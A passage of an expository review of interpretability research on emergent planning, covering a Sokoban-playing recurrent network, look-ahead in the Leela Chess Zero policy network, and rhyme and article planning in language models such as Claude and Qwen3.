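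No model reliably beat the correct baseline of 33.3%, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The best transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, but a model could also get that score by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two. The same models scored at least 99.1% when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, so the difficulty was entirely in the second hop. The paper concludes that the ability emerges late in training and at larger scales.

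Much larger models can do this easily. When Greenblatt put a table of all the possible facts for each hop into the prompt and repeated the question and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It had failed at four hops when it had to recall the facts, so much of the remaining difficulty for such models seems to be retrieving facts from their weights in the middle of a chain.

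## How a Sokoban-playing network forms plans

A Sokoban board shows the whole puzzle, so the difficulty lies in working out the moves, not in retrieving information as with factual questions. Researchers can also check what they read from a network's activations against the moves it goes on to make.

### The game and the network

Research levels usually have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there.

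Researchers train the network by *model-free reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns from rewards and has no separate component that predicts how the board will change. In a typical setup, finishing a level earns 10 points, putting a box on a target earns 1, taking one off costs 1, and every move costs 0.1. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of the reward still to come. Training then changes the weights in proportion to

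(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the move it made, ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest, and g is the reward that followed. Moves that turn out better than expected become more likely, and moves that turn out worse become less likely. No part of this signal specifies a plan, so any planning that results is emergent.

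Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the architecture, which they call DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. In DRC(3,3), the version that later researchers took apart, the numbers stand for its three layers and the three times it runs them per move:

new state = f(f(f(old state, board), board), board)

Each application of f is a *tick*. Each layer's state has 32 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square of the board. Small sets of weights called *kernels* update each number from the 3 × 3 squares around it, so information travels mostly one square at a time. This layout suits a grid puzzle, but the architecture includes no search procedure.

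### What the network's play suggested

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar puzzles, learn from few examples and improve with more time to compute.

After a billion moves of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. I2A, a network with a built-in mechanism for simulating future positions, solved 84%. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by only 3.5%. When it was trained on just 10,000 levels, the gap between its success rates on those levels and on new ones was 6.5%. The gap was 33.5% for a smaller version with one layer applied once.

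To test whether extra time helps the network, researchers made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The network then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and measured a gain of 4.7% from six of these *thinking steps*.

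The network could still have been using rules of thumb instead of planning. A ResNet, an image network with no memory between moves, solved 96% of the standard levels, so we can infer little about how a network finds its moves from its skill on those levels. Thinking steps could also help a network that uses rules of thumb, because information from distant squares takes several ticks to arrive.

### Reading the plan from the activations

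Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) network for 250 million moves. They then used linear probes to look, at each square, for the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either label was "never" if no such move followed. These labels depend on moves the network hasn't made yet, so the researchers could assign them only after the level had ended.

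Each probe used only the 32 activations for a single square in one layer and had just 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. It did far better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw board. Adding the activations of neighboring squares barely helped, so the network stores each planned move at the square where it will happen.

The probe's outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first route took a box down through a corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few ticks, a longer route had replaced the first. In other levels, the routes of two boxes initially led to the same target, and then one switched to another target. The researchers designed these levels to make plans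 easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the network corrects itself.

Two measurements support this account. In 1,000 levels, the researchers made the player stand still for five "thinking steps", which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the arrows predicted its later moves better as the ticks passed. They also built levels with a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor and another pair at its far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target is the obvious move, but it blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any thinking steps, but it needed three thinking steps to do so when the corridors were 14 squares long. This is expected if a route has to spread back from the far end before it can prevent the wrong push.

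### Making the network follow another plan

To find out whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them by steering, adding the probe's direction for a label to the state at a chosen square. They designed levels with a short and a long way to the same result. On the squares of the short route they added the direction for "never", and on the first square of the long route they added the arrow that leads along it. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the longer route. They tried 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs:

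| Layer changed | Longer route for the player | Longer route for a box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Directions from untrained random probes, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases at layer 3. The 27.8% figure, for player routes, varied widely between probes, so it is only a rough baseline.

Interventions can also improve the network's play. It solved none of another 200 corridor levels without thinking steps. Adding a single arrow, either pointing into the corridor or moving the near box out of the way, let it solve such levels immediately. The arrow apparently supplied what the network would otherwise have needed more ticks to compute.

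The results are weaker on hard levels than on these simple ones. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's state at about 24,000 points in hard levels, using a more precise method that raises the score for the desired direction to a set value. The edits changed box pushes as intended in 49.3% of cases and the player's steps in 7.1%, though many of the requested pushes would have ruined the level. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the other directions worked without obviously ruining the level, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.

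The gap between 98.8% and 20.7% for the player is probably due to differences in the situations tested. Bush and colleagues had the player choose between two walking routes. In ordinary play, the planned pushes largely determine where the player has to go, so an arrow for the player alone has less influence.

### When readable plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each checkpoint, they trained new probes to read the network's plans and measured how many more of 1,000 medium levels the network solved with five thinking steps than without them. The probes' performance and the benefit from thinking steps rose together. The network benefited reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plans well. Both developed early, although the plans became slightly more readable throughout training.

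One would expect this timing if the network uses the extra time for planning. But the evidence is still a correlation between two things that both improve with training. Suppressing the arrows from an early checkpoint onward would be a stronger test.

The benefit also depends on level difficulty. In the network trained by Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit appeared within 70 million moves. It then kept growing for a while on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the network got better at recognizing when a medium level requires more computation, and so gained less from the imposed steps.

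### Pacing to gain time

The network can gain extra ticks on its own by moving the player in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, which it sometimes does. Each step loses 0.1 points, so a four-step circle carries a penalty of 0.4. Finishing a level earns 10, so the detour is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points.

Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level, when an incomplete plan does the most damage. In levels that the network could solve only with thinking steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

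Plans were worse than usual when a cycle began. The probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 51% at those moments, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without a cycle. During cycles the score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. Poor plans have more room to improve, which may explain part of that difference.

Better evidence comes from giving the network time to think without walking in circles. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the player then followed the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the networks stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time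 spent on both stayed about the same.

Training therefore favors pacing because it gives the network more computation, though a minority of cycles may be accidents. The network doesn't seem to track whether it is pacing, since a probe for whether the player was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%.

### Where the network stores its moves

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), members of the same group, moved from reading plans to explaining how the weights produce them. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC(3,3) network, 32 in each layer, and found that many can be read without a probe. In one channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the player will push a box down from there. They call channels like this *path channels* and counted 59 of them: 20 for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine several directions.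 Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight pass on the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover the moves after that. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the network stores the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one once the first push is over.

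To test this division, the researchers erased a channel's memory at each step and let the network recompute its values from the current board and the other channels. This removes any plan that the channel was carrying over from earlier steps. They measured how much the share of medium levels solved fell:

| Channels without memory | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
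| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row rules out the number of channels as the explanation, since path channels matter about four times as much as an equal number of other channels. The 10.5% figure shows that the other channels also carry useful information from one step to the next.

Changing the path channels directly also controlled the network better than using the earlier probes. It produced the intended change of move in 86.3% of cases for boxes and 53.2% for the player, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% with the probes. The researchers explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

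### How the network builds a path

In outline, each update of "push right" at a square adds up several influences:

new value = old value + extension from neighboring squares + evidence from the board − rival directions at the same square

The real network passes these sums through further functions that limit and combine them, but the kernels for each part are visible in its weights.

Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is square 7. The player has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets first activate "push right" at both ends of this path, on squares 1 and 6. *Plan extension kernels* then lengthen the path one square at a time, forward from the box to 2 and 3 and backward from the target to 5 and 4. The path is complete after two extensions on each side, whereas a search from the box alone would need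 five.

Other kernels let a path turn, for instance by carrying activation from "push right" to "push down". They are weaker than the kernels that extend a path straight ahead, so paths tend to turn only where they can't continue. Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values that stop a path from running past them. Together, these kernels encode part of a model of the game, including where a push moves a box and which pushes are impossible, even though the network was never trained to predict either.

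The extension kernels also remove bad paths. When a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path and weakens it square by square. On one 20 × 20 level, a path that started from the target went straight on at a junction and later hit a wall. The negative value spread back, and the other branch replaced this one and connected with the path from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

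They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, wherever a planned move had lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term moves can also disappear because of competition.

### How one path wins

At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another and reinforce themselves, so a small lead grows until one direction remains. The researchers tested this with a box that could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both paths appeared at first, but within about two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active. Long-term channels don't compete in this way, so plans for later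 moves can coexist.

To date this mechanism, the researchers compared the average weight from a direction to itself with the average weight from one direction to another:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This measure went from −1 to +1 by about 19 million moves, less than 1% of the training. They describe the change as a rapid phase transition, but the formula exaggerates how sudden it was because it gives +1 whenever the self weight is positive and the cross weight is negative, however small they are. The weights were near zero for the first 10 million moves and kept growing long after 19 million, so the mechanism took shape early but strengthened gradually.

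The 2024 paper reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. It found no place where the network stores the value of each plan. The later work helps answer the question this left open by showing that competing paths exist side by side and that their activations determine which one is chosen.

However, these activations do not estimate reward. The network loses points for every step, so a good estimate would be lower for a longer path. But in one test, researchers started the network with two partly drawn paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, and the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to draw on the longer path, it chose the shorter one. The network normally chooses short routes because they reach the target sooner, and the first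 path to connect suppresses the others.

Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. How convincing this is depends on how thoroughly a system must evaluate its plans to count as one. The network predicts whether a path is possible and drops those that fail, which satisfies Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, but there is no evidence that it compares the rewards different complete plans would bring.

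### Strengthening the kernels for larger boards

The account also explains a failure on large boards and suggests a fix. Since the kernels apply the same calculation at every square, they can run on a board of any size. Only the final part of the network, which turns the state into a move, requires a 10 × 10 grid (the playing area plus its border of walls). The researchers replaced this part with a small probe that chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time. The modified network solved some much larger levels but failed on simple zig-zag corridors of 16 × 16 or larger, however long it ran.

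The path channels show why, since the path faded after 10 to 15 squares on a 40 × 40 version of the level with the junction. If each extension passed on 90% of the activation, for example, 35% would remain after 10 squares and 4% after 30. Training on small boards creates no pressure to make the kernels stronger.

The researchers therefore multiplied the kernels that update the state by a constant. According to the paper's main text, a factor of 1.4 enabled the network to solve the 40 × 40 level. According to its appendix, the factor was 1.2, and a figure there shows the network with a factor of 1.4 stuck in a loop on such a level, unable to abandon a wrong path. The smaller factor seems more likely to be correct, and it also extended success on the zig-zag levels to 25 × 25. In the illustration, it would turn 90% into 108%, so the signal would no longer fade. But stronger kernels also make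 a wrong path harder to erase, which limits this approach.

The researchers edited a network that was already trained and did not train another one differently, and the 40 × 40 result comes from one level. The edit was also less specific than the explanation behind it, because scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update the state. Some of the strength that long paths require must therefore come from outside the path channels' kernels.

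### What the account leaves out

The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The path channels explain each route but not when the network switches between boxes. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can, for no apparent reason, change which plan the network chooses. In one level, the player keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall during play, the network used the new shortcut in some levels but not in others.

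The mechanism appears across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and clear competition in most. They located the channels with an automatic method that only partly agreed with their manual labels, so the comparison is less detailed than the original analysis.

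The 2024 study found that a network with one layer and one tick per move also paces and improves its plans, but doesn't plan as far ahead. The ResNet also has a readable long-term plan, with an F1 score of 84.5% for box pushes. It builds this plan layer by layer in a single pass and starts again at every move, so it can't use thinking steps. A readable plan therefore doesn't require recurrence, but it is unknown whether the ResNet extends and prunes paths in the same way.

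Sokoban suits this kind of search unusually well because boxes and targets give it obvious starting points at both ends, and the network's state has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied recurrent networks that had to find scattered resources in an open-ended world. The networks returned to earlier finds and explored where they were uncertain. Researchers usually associate such behavior with an explicit model of the world, but this evidence is only behavioral.

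## Look-ahead in a chess network and why it can be overruled

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a *policy network* to propose moves. This 15-layer transformer turns a position into a probability for every legal move in a single pass, so it can't gain computing time by pausing, as the Sokoban network can. A slightly smaller version playing without search reached ratings over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

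The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can attend to every other. A move's score depends only on the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the *target square*). If the network also computes later moves, their target squares are a natural place to look for evidence of this.

### Learning from the results of search

The full engine uses the policy network to guide a tree search, which tries out moves, replies and further moves. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

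Q + c · P · √(N_total) / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, N_total is the total number of tries across all moves in the position, and c sets the weight of this term. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that followed the move. These evaluations come from the network's second output, the *value head*, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. The search therefore starts with the moves that the policy network favors and shifts toward those that lead to better evaluations.

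In training, the policy network learns to predict the share of search visits each move receives. A sacrifice that forces checkmate looks bad on the current board, but the search will visit it most. The network could predict this by working out the moves that follow, or by learning what good sacrifices usually look like. The training signal doesn't specify either method, so any look-ahead would be emergent.

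### Evidence from the third move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles from Lichess to look for this ability. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

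The puzzle set contains about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000, that Leela solves but a much weaker network doesn't. The weaker network had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, which removed puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve. It also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that there was only one plausible line.

Activation patching required a second, slightly different board for each puzzle. The researchers added or removed a pawn, or moved another piece, and kept changes that made Leela stop choosing the right move but hardly affected the weaker network. Patching between such boards mostly tests calculations that the weaker network can't do.

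They patched one square at a time and measured the change in the right move's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's target and the altered square, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. So in the example, the choice of the knight move depends on what the network has stored at h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

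One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights for a position. Setting only the weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

Other heads carry information between squares along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except back to where the rook came from. In 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, interventions like this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what a piece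 could do from its new square.

The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's target. It scores each candidate square y by comparing its vector h(y) with the vector h(t) at the first move's target:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + constant

U and V are learned matrices. The probe found the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. The 92% applies only to forced lines that Leela solves.

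The selection of puzzles also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first piece just landed, compared with 47% before filtering. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were weaker, and the single attention weight in layer 12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. Part of the mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

### Further ahead and along other lines

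*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the same player's third and fourth turns. The probe became less accurate with each turn. For the seventh move, it did only slightly better than on a random network, and patching that move's target square had only a small effect, so seven moves is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

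The effect of patching a future move also depended on where the preceding pieces landed. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. It was weaker when all three moves had different target squares, and weakest when the player captured the piece the opponent had just moved. This order was the same for the third and fifth moves and roughly the same for the seventh. The layer-12 head also carried information from the fifth move's target square back to the first's. These results suggest that the network applies one mechanism at several distances instead of learning a separate one for each turn.

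Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play per puzzle. To find out whether the network compares lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the lines compete. The evidence is limited because each group of puzzles in this analysis contained only 36 to 111 puzzles. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Neither paper traces the network's full algorithm through its weights, whereas researchers have done this for much of the Sokoban network.

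### Forgotten puzzles

Because Jenner and colleagues included only puzzles that Leela solves, they couldn't see what happens when look-ahead points to one move and the network chooses another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such cases with a version of the logit lens. Leela rescales its residual stream within every layer, so they kept the rescaling in the later layers but zeroed those layers' other contributions. This gave a complete set of move probabilities for each layer.

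In a tournament between these intermediate versions, ratings rose from 993 after layer 5 (layers are numbered 0 to 14) to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the output. But in some puzzles, the right move ranked first in an earlier layer and then fell from first place. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*.

They collected 8,648 of them using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required that Leela find the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, which excludes lines beyond the network's ability. About 87% involve a sacrifice and 46% end in checkmate. In 68%, Leela chose a quiet move instead.

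In one forced mate in two, the first move is a queen capture on f1. Its probability was 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% at the output, where a queen move to c8 ranked first with 37%. But the capture had already ranked first after layer 0, with 46%, long before the network could have calculated the mate. Early layers often favor captures, and a puzzle counts as forgotten if even one layer ranked the right move first, so some of these early solutions must be correct only by chance.

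The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches at random squares. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the example, removing the single attention weight in layer 12 reduced the capture's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still supporting the right move at the output.

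The test of whether the earlier solution depended on look-ahead used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the same attention weight displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when the other 4,095 weights were removed. Removing a similar weight in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These percentages are lower bounds on how often the solution depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes. The experiments therefore provide direct evidence for only a minority of the puzzles that look-ahead produced a solution which the network then dropped.

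Even so, an algorithm in a network can affect the output without determining it. Patching measures how much one calculation contributes to a move's score, but other calculations may contribute more. To establish that look-ahead determines Leela's choice, researchers would have to compare its contribution with those of competing calculations, including in positions where Leela chooses the wrong move. In those positions, Leela may still have calculated the right move.

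Leela's value head can identify the better move once it is on the board, but it does not predict the win beforehand. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after Leela's chosen move. The network evaluated each of these new positions in a separate pass, so the comparison does not show that it had the solution at the puzzle itself. There, the value head put the chance of winning at only 21.6% on average, compared with 75.6% after the right move.

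### A preference for safe play

For 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have displaced it. To find out what the late layers favor, Sandmann and colleagues used measures of king safety and threats from an older engine, Stockfish 8. For each measure c, they calculated how much a layer's move probabilities π would change it on average:

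preference = Σ π(m) · [c(after move m) − c(before)]

Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favored attacking moves. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered the network against its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They found the direction in the residual stream that most increases this preference and subtracted a multiple of it at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the best single setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separately collected forgotten puzzles.

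This supports the idea that a preference for safety displaces the solutions, but steering might help just by making aggressive moves more likely. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering must do more than protect solutions the network has already found.

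Two of the paper's checks suggest that a bias toward forcing moves isn't the whole explanation. Steering with the measure of the opponent's threats helped more than that measure's ability to pick out forcing moves would predict. Steering toward attacking play at layer 2 was also nearly as effective. In the forgotten puzzles recovered this way, the right move's probability changed little in the middle layers and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer, so steering mainly weakened the late override.

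*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar example in a newer Leela network. In a position where a queen move gives immediate checkmate, the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin, Jin and colleagues traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defense. This is a single case, but the method is different. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, although they tested the cause in only one.

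### Whether the network is wrong to overrule

Most sacrifices lose, so caution is usually sensible. The final layer also raises the network's rating by about 600 points. Perhaps training produced a good compromise, and the puzzles are the rare positions where it fails.

Sandmann and colleagues answer part of this objection by running the training search on each forgotten puzzle. The search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average and ranked it first in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have had to predict the solution, so the training objective doesn't reward caution here. But they probably never did, so the result is compatible with a preference that works well on ordinary positions and carries over to unusual ones.

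The override may even help on average. The final layer increases the error in predicting the search result by 0.51 on the forgotten puzzles but reduces it by 0.50 on solved puzzles, and the researchers' solved set is almost three times as large. The solved puzzles were selected because the final layer gets them right, so this comparison favors it. Still, removing the final layer would be a poor remedy.

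Search corrects most of these mistakes when the full engine plays. The researchers compared the normal engine with one that took its move probabilities from layer 13, and measured how often each found the right first move in the forgotten puzzles:

| Positions searched | Normal output | Output from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

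The override therefore costs the engine some extra search but rarely the right move. A network that plays without search has no such correction.

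## How language models prepare for words they have not yet written

Each word a language model writes limits what it can write next. A model that has written "Someone who handles financial records is a" can't continue with "accountant" without a grammatical error. To write "an" instead, it needs information about the noun before writing it. Similarly, the second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end in a particular sound, which is easier if the model has chosen an ending before it starts the line.

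*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides this ability into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model internally represents a word or concept at least two tokens ahead, and this representation causes the model to write it. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the later word. In the example, forward planning would produce "accountant" and backward planning would produce "an".

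Forward planning alone can be trivial. When a model reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital, so the representation of Austin doesn't affect that choice. Hanna and Ameisen therefore call something planning only if the representation of the future word also influences the words leading up to it.

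### Candidate rhymes at the line break

In the best-known experiment, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line-break token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing whatever made sense and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

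The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green" from another poem. They tried this at each token in turn. It affected the final word only when they did it at the line break, which is evidence of forward planning.

Researchers also found that the model plans backward from a word it has not yet written. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which contributed to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison.

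In 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. It did so even when the word didn't rhyme, as in "who tried to be helpful and green" after a first line ending in "Claude". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their replacement model had no features for some of the words.

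In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method. They trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference between them at the line break. Claude then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

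### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler case, choosing between "a" and "an", on five models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In a related task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but didn't match the verb to it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they wrote "are 1 dog" instead of "is 1 dog".

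In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an". To test whether models use such planning features, the researchers set them to zero in examples that a model got right, and multiplied them by five in examples it got wrong. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely and multiplying them made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often fail. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect on "a", probably because "a" is the default and the model can choose it without knowing the noun.

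The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers froze all the other features, which left only the direct effect. The interventions then had much less influence, so the model does use an intermediate step between the noun and the article.

### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen also studied couplets, as did Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, and Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*. All three studies tried to change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line:

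| Study | Models | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, 1–32 billion parameters | Add the average difference between two rhymes, times 1.5, at one token |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6–14 billion | Multiply features for the original rhyme by −3 and features for a new one by 7 |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, 0.6–70 billion | Replace the activation at one token with that from a couplet with another rhyme |

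Maar and colleagues report both kinds of planning in every model they tested. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In all but the weakest models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

To measure backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have led toward it. Lines written while a model was steered toward a different rhyme led to the new rhyme about as reliably. The researchers also steered models toward a different noun in the answer to a question, and the article before the noun changed to match.

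Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but no strong backward planning. In their larger models, steering produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. They then removed the last word from the original and steered lines and let the model complete each while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often in both cases, so the earlier words that steering had changed did not make the rhyme more likely.

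Their attribution graphs suggest why. The rhyme has little influence on most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that recognize the end of a line of poetry make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with. The exceptions are mostly short phrases. For instance, a feature for "night" may already be active before the model writes "in the night".

Ma and Rui compared the information a probe can read from a model with the information the model uses. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's activations at the line break and at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the line-break probe was more accurate by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the other two model families, the gap was clear only in the largest models.

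Patching the line break at all layers changed the rhyme in 67% of samples for Gemma 3 27B, but in only 1% for Qwen3 32B and 2% for Llama 3 70B. Patching the last word of the first line worked in about 75% of samples for each of the other two models. In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from that word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Each rate comes from only five pairs of couplets with 20 samples each, but the difference between Gemma and the other two is too large to be chance, and steering showed the same pattern in these three models.

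### Why the three studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues count any position at the end of the first line where steering changes the rhyme, including the last word. But that word determines the rhyme. Steering it usually works best in the lower layers, and may do little more than make the model act as if the line had ended in "bright" instead of "wing". The model could still choose its rhyme just before writing it.

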